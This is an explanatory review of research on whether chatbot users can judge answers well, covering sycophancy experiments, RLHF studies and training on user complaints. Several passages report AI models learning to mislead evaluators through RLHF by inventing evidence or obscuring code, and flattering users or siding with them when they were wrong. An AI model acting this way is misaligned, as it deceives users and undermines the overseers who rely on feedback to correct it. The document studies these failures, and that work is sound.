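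An AI judge could do better when it saw the agent's actions as well as the chat. Across about 3,700 conversations with 25 versions of AI agents, the agent had failed in 20% of those the judge approved, compared with 40% overall. The advantage was much smaller on the 150 conversations that the people had rated: the agent had failed in 48% of those approved by one AI judge and 51% of those approved by another, compared with 57% overall. Even when they could see the actions, the judges still had to notice a single wrong step among many correct ones.

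Bodhwani and colleagues also looked at maths tutoring, where people had rated 31 conversations at least 8 out of 10. The mathematics was wrong in 12 of them. One problem was to find how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The AI tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. The conversation got 10 out of 10. Multiplying 30 by 11 reveals the mistake, but people often ask for tutoring because they aren't sure how to work out the answer.

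### When experts disagree about the error

Emotional support replies can't be checked against a database, so *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) used trained annotators as its standard. GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The study focused mainly on "endorsement", which is when a reply agrees with the writer's account of what caused a problem or who was to blame.

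Two AI judges rated nearly 9,000 replies and found more endorsement from the "friend" than from the "therapist". For example, the friend's replies were 13 percentage points more likely to agree with the writer about why something had happened. A group of 94 American adults then rated 90 of the replies and found all three kinds about equally helpful (2.73 out of 4 for the plain replies, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist).

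The adults also looked for endorsement directly. In a set of 60 replies, two annotators from a professional counselling programme both marked the same kind of endorsement in 30 instances. In 18 of those (60%), a majority of the adults who rated the reply also identified it. When both annotators found no endorsement, the adults agreed 86% of the time.

These adults weren't the users, despite the paper's title. The posts came from strangers on Reddit, who never rated the replies. The trained annotators also agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa 0.40), so 30 instances that both had marked are a small and selective test. As Chi and colleagues point out, endorsement can be the right response to someone who has been treated unfairly. The experiment shows that readers can find a reply helpful without noticing how far it takes the poster's side, but not that they were wrong to find it helpful.

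### Training that makes errors harder to find

Training a model can change the errors it makes, and so how well readers spot them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small open models from 2023. One answered two-option questions about passages averaging around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers trained each model further to score well on an imitation of human approval, then compared how people judged its work before and after.

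Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers about the passages and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
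|---|---|---|---|
| Passages; earlier judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Passages; votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs; two simple tests | +14.3 points | Up 18.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but evaluators approved of their work more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The passage model learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for a false answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Nobody had instructed either model to mislead, and the result fits Lang and colleagues' theory that training favours whatever looks best to the judge.

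The second row is the most relevant to askers. Its model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, and it learned to write arguments that misled outside evaluators. Askers and outsiders must therefore have shared some weaknesses. However, those askers weren't voting on questions about long passages, and the experiment didn't test whether the trained model would have misled them too.

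These models were weak even in 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers for the passages, so careful readers could find them without special knowledge. The evaluators who had three minutes lacked time, and a developer can pay people to spend longer.

### Outsiders miss errors too

These experiments are weak evidence against letting askers judge, because the people who judged poorly were outsiders. This was true of those who failed to notice endorsement, those who were satisfied with failed tasks, and the evaluators who missed errors in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who were skilled and had money at stake. Wen and colleagues also cite *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by Hosking and colleagues, as evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. A developer who replaces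 askers with ordinary paid annotators therefore loses the askers' knowledge of their own intent and may not get better verification.

The students' verdicts on programs correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the programs worked (0.49), so agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, as it was for Chu and colleagues' annotators. Shekar and colleagues found bias even among experts, who rated AI medical answers significantly higher when they didn't know where the answers came from.

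An outside judge can verify an answer better than the asker only if the judge has something the asker lacks, such as training, time or access to records. Several of the researchers used such judges, including the four physicians and the untimed readers, to set their standard of quality.

### Who can check what

Code is the usual example of an answer that an asker can check at once, because running it exposes some errors immediately. But the students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs and still got nearly half their verdicts wrong after the model was trained. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests for each program, mostly with simple inputs, while the full set had about 34 tests per problem.

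Suppose a program gives the wrong result for one input in ten. If testers pick inputs at random, the chance of missing the fault with k tests is:

P(miss) = (1 − 0.1)^k

Two tests miss the fault 81% of the time, and 34 tests miss it about 3% of the time. Testers who use only simple inputs will miss the fault more often if the program fails mainly on complicated ones. The model in the experiment had trained against the two simplest tests, so its remaining errors were likely to be on complicated inputs.

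Unlike those students, an asker who writes a program to rename their holiday photos needs it to work only on their own photos, and they can test that by running it on a copy of the folder. A fault that appears only with a million files doesn't matter to them, though it would matter to a company that sold the program. An asker who is a poor judge of whether code is correct can therefore still be a good judge of whether it works for them.

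The same distinction applies to other tasks, so it makes more sense to sort the things that need checking than to sort whole subjects.

| What needs checking | The asker | An outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Length, format, language | Sees it at once | Sees it at once |
| Fit with the asker's circumstances and taste | Usually knows on reading | Knows only what the request or a note reveals |
| Whether code works on the asker's own data | Can run it | Needs the data and the expected result |
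| Whether code works on unusual inputs | Needs many tests | Needs many tests |
| Whether a cited page supports a claim | Can open the page | Can open the page |
| Whether an agent changed an order | Can look at the account | Needs access to the records |
| Whether medical or legal information is right | Usually needs an expert | Needs to be an expert, or to consult one |
| Whether a reply takes the asker's side too readily | Knows more of the events, but is involved in them | Is not involved, but usually hears only one side |

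Search Arena's users could have opened the cited pages, but their votes suggest that many didn't, or that they didn't mind what they found. A paid annotator can be required to open every link, while an asker who wants a quick answer has less patience for checking, unless a mistake would be serious.

For the tenant who wants to leave a lease early, a single answer can involve most of these checks. The tenant can see at once whether the suggested letter is too long and whether they can afford the fee it offers the landlord. If the answer says that tenants may leave when a boiler stays broken, they need a lawyer to check that. If it says that many leases contain a break clause and theirs may too, the tenant can check their own lease in five minutes, which a lawyer who had only the chat could not do.

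## Experiments on whether users reward agreement

The tenant can check their own lease more easily than a lawyer could, but unlike an outside annotator, they have a stake in the result. If the landlord broke the lease by neglecting the boiler, the tenant was right all winter and owes nothing. If not, they may have to pay to leave.

Askers often have a stake in the answer, because they ask about a belief they hold, work they have done or the way they treated somebody. This gives them a reason other than accuracy to approve of an answer. To find out how much this matters, researchers give people answers that agree or disagree with them and compare the ratings.

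### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They compared AI replies that approved of the user's behaviour in a conflict and replies that disapproved.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being someone in one of four conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in all four. Each participant read one reply, wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and rated the reply and their own position. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. The agreeable model approved of users' actions about as often as leading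 commercial systems do.

| Effect of approval, on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

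Approving replies also raised people's trust in the model's competence and integrity. In their messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

Agreement had a real but moderate effect on ratings. The published margins of error imply that quality ratings in the live chats had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the agreeable model would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the critical model about 59% of the time. A reward model trained on many such ratings could still learn to favour approval, because askers share this bias.

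In the first experiment, whether replies sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how people rated their quality or how far they felt in the right, so people weren't just responding to a friendly tone. In the second, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People gave higher ratings to replies they thought came from a person, but approval changed their view of the conflict just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

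The comparison was with disapproving replies, so the results could reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for agreement. There was no neutral group, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often took replies meant as neutral for approval. Participants also never saw two replies side by side, so their ratings don't directly show which one they would have chosen.

Approval had a weaker effect on people who discussed their own conflicts than on people who imagined one, which is a little surprising if a personal stake makes agreement attractive. People who had lived through a quarrel may have been harder to sway because they already had a firm view of it. The difference could also come from the format, since a live chat differs from a single written reply, or from the imagined conflicts, which Cheng and colleagues had chosen because readers thought the poster was clearly in the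 wrong. The experiments still show that an imagined stake is enough to make people prefer approval.

For a developer who collects ratings, the more serious problem may be that approving replies made people surer they were in the right. That gives them more reason to think the reply accurate, so their rating isn't an independent check on the answer, because the answer has already influenced it.

### Readers who know less

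Reddit's readers have only the poster's account of a quarrel so, like a paid annotator, they know much less about it than the poster does. But they have no reputation to protect in the dispute, and many of them read the same post.

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts in which readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one case in which the poster had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

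A reader could judge this case from the poster's account alone, because the mistake was visible in it. A verdict against the author of a one-sided account is generally stronger evidence than a verdict in their favour. People tend to leave out what makes them look bad, so if readers condemn them anyway, the missing details would probably not have helped. When readers side with the author, the other person's version might have changed their minds.

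These readers had an easier job than an outside judge usually would, because Cheng and colleagues picked posts with a clear consensus. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about quarrels in which both people have a point. The verdicts also reflect the norms of one online community, although the researchers got similar results when they used crowd workers' judgments instead. An AI judge would have no stake in the quarrel, but it may share the assistants' tendency to take the author's side, so a developer can't simply replace the asker with one.

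The live chats leave another gap in the evidence, because no outside readers judged the real conflicts that participants discussed. Readers had judged the imagined conflicts, so participants who preferred approval in those cases were at odds with an outside standard. Some of the people who discussed real conflicts had probably done nothing wrong, in which case the agreeable model was right, the critical one was mistaken, and there was nothing to apologise for. Asking outside readers to judge each participant's account of the quarrel would have shown how often the agreeable model was wrong, and whether people liked it just as much when it was.

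### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied beliefs instead of conduct. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots built on four language models. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them, and chose to talk to the agreeable ones when they had the option. That choice is useful evidence because it shows what people did as well as how they rated the chatbots.

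After a brief conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. A disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People who had talked to an agreeable chatbot were also more likely to consider themselves better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* noted that the study was a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

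Rathje and colleagues attributed people's enjoyment of agreeable chatbots to validation, and the change in their attitudes to a one-sided selection of facts. If that is right, removing the compliments from an answer could make it less enjoyable but no less misleading. A developer could also have the chatbot acknowledge the tenant's frustration about the boiler while giving a balanced account of the law.

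People considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Similarly, many of Cheng and colleagues' participants called the approving model "objective", "fair" or "honest". If a developer had asked these users whether an answer was fair, as a check on flattery, they would have given the flattering answers good marks for that too.

Political opinions, like the live chats, have no agreed set of correct answers to be judged against. A person who preferred the agreeable chatbot may have rejected good arguments or bad ones, and some of the people who became more certain may have been right to. The experiments show that people like agreement and that it affects them, but not how often it leads them to prefer a worse answer.

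### When outsiders choose the agreeable answer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment that used questions with known answers, but the judges weren't the askers. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that you should wait half an hour after eating before you swim. In each test, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One answer explained why the user was wrong, and the other argued that the user was right. To make the false answers persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

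Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. When the truthful answer corrected the user without explanation, the reward model scored the false one higher in 95% of cases across all the misconceptions.

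The crowd workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so agreeable answers can win even when outsiders judge them. But someone with no stake in a belief gains little from seeing it confirmed, so the workers more likely found the arguments convincing. Some may also have shared the misconceptions, which were common. Either way, the workers didn't verify the answers well enough, whereas users who like being told they are right might still prefer agreeable answers after any amount of fact-checking.

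Sharma and colleagues also checked whether people had favored agreement in existing training data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a human preference dataset published by Anthropic. It rated each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or better matched to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped an answer, and no feature changed its chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

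A small preference for agreement can have large effects when a developer optimizes strongly for it. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, then had Claude 2's reward model choose the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the chosen answers still agreed with the user, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge chose from the same answers.

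Those models are now several generations old, and their reward model had learned from AI judgments as well as human ones. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured more recent open models at each available stage of training. The habit of giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every model that had received further training. The later training is therefore a likely source of the habit, but it includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so human votes may not be the only cause.

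### Substance and flattery in 50,000 votes

The largest set of votes gives a more favourable picture of users. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) analyses about 50,000 choices between AI models by 23,707 people in Britain and the United States. Each person talked to two unnamed models about whatever mattered to them, then picked the better one. They were close to real askers, although they were in a study and some may not have had a pressing need.

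AI judges scored the conversations for how well each model achieved the user's goal, how much it flattered the user, and a dozen other features. Prolific then found that wins by a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering were 2.49 times as common as wins by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. Unlike Search Arena's visitors, these people didn't favour longer answers.

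Prolific sells access to study participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary people's judgments are worth paying for. The ratio also leaves out many votes, including those in which one answer was both more effective and more flattering. An answer counted as "effective" if an AI judge thought it had achieved the user's goal, and nobody checked whether the answers were true. Balepur and colleagues found with their research reports that AI judges can be poor at recognising what a user wanted.

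Even so, the same analysis found that flattery helps an answer win. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it scores one standard deviation higher than the other answer on a feature.

| Feature | All votes pooled | After allowing for how strong each model is |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Odds of 1.28 for substance correspond to winning about 56% of the time, and odds of 1.12 for flattery to about 53%. Substance therefore counts for more, and a good answer usually beats a flattering one. But flattery still helps when substance is held constant, and the two are almost unrelated across answers (correlation 0.04), so a model can gain from flattery without giving up any substance.

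Users who value substance more than flattery can still teach a model to flatter, because flattery can make up for weaker substance and is easier to add. The usual formula for reward models adds advantages on a logarithmic scale. After controlling for model strength, an answer that is one standard deviation behind in substance can make up for it by being ln 1.28 / ln 1.12, or about 2.2, standard deviations ahead in flattery. In the pooled votes, a lead of about 1.4 standard deviations is enough.

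Prolific says pooling the votes more than doubles the measured reward for flattery because some weak models happen to be sycophantic. That seems backwards. Weak models lose more often, so their flattery should make flattery look less successful. Pooling would exaggerate the effect if models that win for other reasons also tend to flatter more. In any case, a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn the larger reward.

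The damage might not show up in a ranking. When Prolific removed the estimated effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence, the new order of models correlated 0.99 with the old one. If every developer trained on these votes, all the models could become more flattering while the order stayed the same. Prolific found no sign of this across the industry, since newer models in its data flatter no more than older ones. But a single product can become more flattering, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed.

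HUMAINE also covers a much wider range of requests than the experiments on quarrels and politics. Some, such as a request for a packing list, give the model no side to take. Including them in the average will make the effect of agreement look small, even if it is large whenever the user has a stake. Prolific's published figures don't separate requests in which the user has a stake from the rest.

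### Three meanings of approval

The tenant may give the answer about the boiler a thumbs-up because it was right about the law, because it suited them by offering an affordable way to leave by March, or because it took their side against the landlord. A developer usually wants to reward only accuracy and fit.

Asking people to rate each quality separately doesn't help much. Prolific had people rate task performance, style, flow and trust as well as choose an overall winner, and a single underlying factor accounted for 65% of the variation in the ratings. People who liked a model tended to like everything about it. The users who thought agreeable chatbots were unbiased also had trouble judging one quality apart from how much they liked the chatbot.

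A second judge may label an answer as flattery when the user doesn't see it that way. For example, an AI judge might mark "You were right to complain" as flattery when a tenant thinks it is true. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed five ways of measuring sycophancy in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and concluded that research on it doesn't evaluate how people perceive the responses.

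Accuracy and agreement are hard to tell apart in ordinary chats because askers are often right. Suppose 80% of the beliefs people mention in their requests are true. A user who checked nothing and always voted for the answer that agreed with them would choose the accurate answer 80% of the time, and could easily be mistaken for a careful judge. To tell the difference, a researcher needs askers with true beliefs and askers with false ones, and has to give some people in each group an answer that agrees with them and the rest an answer that doesn't. The approval rates might look like this (the figures are invented).

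| | Answer agrees | Answer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Asker's belief is true | 80% approve | 40% approve |
| Asker's belief is false | 70% approve | 50% approve |

Accurate answers agree with a true belief or disagree with a false one. They win approval 65% of the time on average, compared with 55% for inaccurate answers, so accuracy raises approval by 10 percentage points. Agreement raises it by 30 points, from 45% to 75%. A researcher who studied only askers with true beliefs would have seen approval fall from 80% to 40% when the answer was wrong, and might have concluded that these askers were excellent judges of accuracy.

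None of these experiments had all four groups. Sharma and colleagues knew which answers were true, but they tested only false beliefs and used only outside judges. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned approval and disapproval and so showed that taking someone's side raises ratings, but they had no verdict on the real conflicts. Prolific's analysis comes closest to separating all three meanings in real votes. It estimated the effects of flattery, achieving the user's goal, and fitting the answer to the user's situation. After allowing for substance, fit was associated with 1.17 times the odds of winning, a slightly larger increase than for flattery. But these are correlations between votes and an AI judge's scores, and a factual error that the AI judge missed would count as substance.

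Another method is to keep the answer the same and change who reads it. A researcher could show the claim about the boiler to tenants and landlords and ask each whether it is correct. Its accuracy is the same for both groups, so if tenants call it correct far more often, their side of the dispute is a likely reason. Another possible reason is that landlords know more about tenancy law. Randomly assigning people to play tenant or landlord would even out knowledge between the groups, but the participants would have no real lease at stake.

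With chatbots, a researcher can also reverse the question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. A chatbot is likely to agree in either case, and it can't be right both times. If people with opposite views both approve of the answers they get, at least one group has approved of a false answer. The researcher can tell this without knowing how film lengths have changed.

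To isolate the effect of fit, a researcher would have to keep the legal content and the sympathy the same and change only the circumstances the advice is written for. The tenant could read two versions, one for somebody who, like the tenant, must leave by March and can spare a month's rent, and the other for somebody with no savings and no deadline. Both would be equally accurate and kind about the boiler, so if the tenant preferred the first, the reason would be that it suited their circumstances.

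## What happened when models were trained on users' feedback

A developer who trains a model on ordinary chats can't vary accuracy, fit and agreement one at a time, and users' reactions reflect all three at once. Written corrections are the easiest reactions to interpret, because in them users state something that the request left out.

### Rewriting answers to meet complaints

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether users' corrections make good training data. They took conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs, and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users were mostly trying out and comparing models. They used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in the conversations, but it was not very reliable. On hand-labelled conversations, 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were correctly marked, and it found only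 36% of all the feedback.

GPT-4o-mini then wrote two new answers to each request that had drawn a complaint, one after reading the old answer and the complaint, and one from the request alone. Liu and colleagues trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate each set of answers separately, using 20,000 conversations each time. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. Each table cell gives two scores, first for training on answers written without the complaint, then for training on answers written with it.

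| Model and source of the chats | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53, 6.68 | 28.7, 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38, 6.86 | 28.0, 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87, 5.86 | 49.0, 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77, 6.32 | 51.7, 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised MT-Bench scores in three of four cases but lowered WildBench scores in all four. With the complaint, Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before this training.

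Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests may be clearer and more complete, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the stated ones less closely. That would fit the information argument, since a complaint adds little about intent when the request is already clear. Another possible cause is the way the method pairs requests with answers. If the tenant complains that they have to leave by March, the new answer may mention March, but the request paired with it in the training data doesn't. A model trained on enough of these pairs might learn to invent details its user never gave.

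### Whether the judges missed the improvement

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that users' complaints help models improve their answers, but that AI judges overlook the improvement. In their experiment on real chats, a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revised 1,000 answers with and without the user's complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was then given the complaint and checked whether each revision had dealt with it. In a separate comparison, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

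| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without seeing the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Problem fixed after seeing the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the informed revision, all cases | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the uninformed revision, all cases | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge preferred the informed revision, where only that one fixed the problem | 34% | 54% |

The judge's overall preference for uninformed revisions needn't be a mistake, because both revisions may fix the problem and the uninformed one may be better in other ways. The evidence against the judge is in the last row, which covers only the cases where the informed revision had worked and the uninformed one hadn't (215 for the large model and 274 for the small one).

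The strength of this evidence depends on how "fixed" was defined. A revision counted as fixed if it did what the user had asked for, so the model that read the complaint had the criterion the checker would use. If the user was mistaken, a revision that adopted the mistake could still count as fixed, and a judge that preferred the other revision may have been right.

The checker was also unreliable on the real chats, where its kappa with a human was only 0.24. Suppose it wrongly passes a share f of the failed revisions and wrongly rejects a share g of the successful ones. Then:

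measured gap = (1 − f − g) × true gap

If the checker makes these errors equally often for both kinds of revision, the complaint will look less useful than it was. But an informed revision is likely to reuse the user's wording, and a careless checker might mistake that for a fix. The errors would then favour informed revisions and could exaggerate the gap.

The large model's results raise a similar doubt. The judge's preference for the informed revision barely rose, from 32.5% to 34%, when the comparison was narrowed to cases where only that revision had worked. Narrowing it this way should have made the choice much easier, so either the judge failed to detect the improvements or many of them weren't improvements.

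The choice of complaints also limits the result. A filter kept only feedback that would apply to any asker, which removed about half the complaints and left those about factual errors, faulty logic, safety and missing essentials. A well-informed outsider could have found many of these faults, so the experiment tests users' ability to find errors more than their knowledge of what they meant.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' second test is more convincing. They took o3's answers to 500 hard questions about programming, mathematics and logic, and had a model introduce four kinds of error. In one example, it removed the condition limiting a database command to inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Because the researchers knew what was wrong, they could measure success properly. The checker also agreed well with a human (kappa 0.81). Feedback that explained the fix raised the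 large model's success rate from 86% to 96%, and the small model's from under half to about 80%.

When only the informed revision had fixed the planted error, the judge chose it in 55% of the large model's cases and 81% of the small model's. So AI judges overlook some valid corrections, but less often than the results from real chats suggested. In an initial test with a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge was right 95% of the time. The paper's title, which says that language models "can not" detect the signal in user feedback, is too strong.

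Judges seem to miss the same errors they would miss as writers. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose correctly 88% of the time for errors it had been able to fix unaided, and 72% of the time for errors where it had needed the feedback.

This explains some of what Liu and colleagues found. When they hid the complaint from a reward model, it preferred the informed rewrite in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. When they included the complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%. Hiding the complaint thus accounts for most of the informed rewrites' disadvantage, but they still won less than half the time when it was included. They may have kept other weaknesses from the old answers, whereas the fresh rewrites were generated without those answers. Hiding the complaint also doesn't explain the losses on WildBench, where the judge was marking answers to different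 questions.

### Training on complaints at Meta

Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but didn't train a model on them. Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta did, in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). They first had GPT-4o sort the messages in WildChat. In about 27% of them, the user was trying again and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% contained praise.

For each complaint, the researchers paired the original answer with a rewrite that took the complaint into account. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs using direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate reward model. This method makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point.

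Each request also came with a "persona", a summary of the user's tastes drawn from their earlier chats. In a sample of 5,000 users, 50% seemed to prefer full answers and 36% concise ones. A persona gives the model some of the context missing from the request, which it needs to answer these users differently. In a second method, designed for requests without a complaint, the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model given the persona picked the best and the worst.

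| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Wins against ChatGPT in users' later chats | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites made without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites made with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without the persona | 47.9% | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with the persona | 51.3% | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The gains over the starting model are large, but most of them didn't depend on users' feedback. On the later chats, rewriting without the complaint added 13.8 points, and including the complaint added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which are sets of general questions not tied to particular users, including the complaint added about a point or less. Knowledge of users seems to help mainly with those users, as one would expect if the feedback contains information about their intent.

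Jin and colleagues also filtered the training data, discarding any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. Training on users' complaints raised scores by 23.4 points on the user-based tests and 17.7 on the standard ones with the filter, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. The reward model therefore strongly influenced which complaints the assistant learned from.

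None of the users who asked the questions judged the results. For the later chats, OpenAI's o3 inferred each user's preferences from their earlier conversations and compared the new answer with ChatGPT's original. GPT-4 Turbo judged the two standard tests. Jin and colleagues also recruited ten outside annotators to judge 50 answers each. The annotators preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 73% and 74% of the time, but they were reading other people's conversations. In Balepur and colleagues' study of research reports, AI judges did little better than chance at identifying real users' complaints, so o3's judgment of what a WildChat user would like isn't strong evidence either.

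The users' complaints may not have matched the answers they were paired with. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to go between them. A user might have complained, for example, that ChatGPT gave no figures, but Llama's replacement included many.

Mathematics provided a more direct test of accuracy. Simulated users pointed out which step of a solution looked wrong, without giving the right answer, and training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. These benchmarks have answer keys, so the gain doesn't depend on a judge's taste. But human annotators had already marked the mistakes for the simulated users, whereas real users often can't tell which step is wrong.

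### Learning from the next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) dropped both the rewriting and the reward model. Its method is based on how the model would have answered if it had known what the user would say next.

In their example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they had asked for yes or no only. The researchers then show the model the original request along with the objection, and measure how likely each word of the old answer has become. (Strictly, they do this for tokens.) For each word, the training signal is:

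A = ln [ P(word, given the chat and the user's next message) / P(word, given the chat alone) ]

If the objection lowers the probability of "water" from 0.60 to 0.03 (invented numbers), A is about −3.0, and training makes the model less likely to write the word there. When A is positive, training makes the word more likely. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing from the message.

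Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a collection chosen for its feedback. The model improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five main measures. When it was trained on 14,000 randomly picked conversations instead, three measures rose by 0.3 to 1.4 points, one was almost unchanged, and the score for hard programming and mathematics questions fell by 0.6. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard questions.

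Two of the five measures don't rely on an AI judge. IFEval uses programs to check whether answers follow explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam. Training on the selected chats raised Qwen3-8B's scores on these two measures by 1.1 and 0.8 points, so the benefit is small but not limited to what AI judges prefer.

The method adapts to individuals much faster, at least in simulation. When an AI model played a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its earlier version in more than 95% of comparisons after 200 messages, though the model that played the user also judged the answers.

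This approach has a weakness when users are wrong. It trains the model on its own reaction to what the user says, and Yao and colleagues found that models often abandon an answer when the user objects. Suppose the assistant explains the law correctly and the tenant insists that the landlord broke the lease first. If reading this makes the model favour the tenant, training then teaches it to agree before anyone objects. None of the five measures tests for that. Kleine Buening and colleagues do warn that users' messages could reward misleading answers, and that the method by itself can't separate harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

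### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to the company, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each chat. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, and it finished about a day later.

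OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

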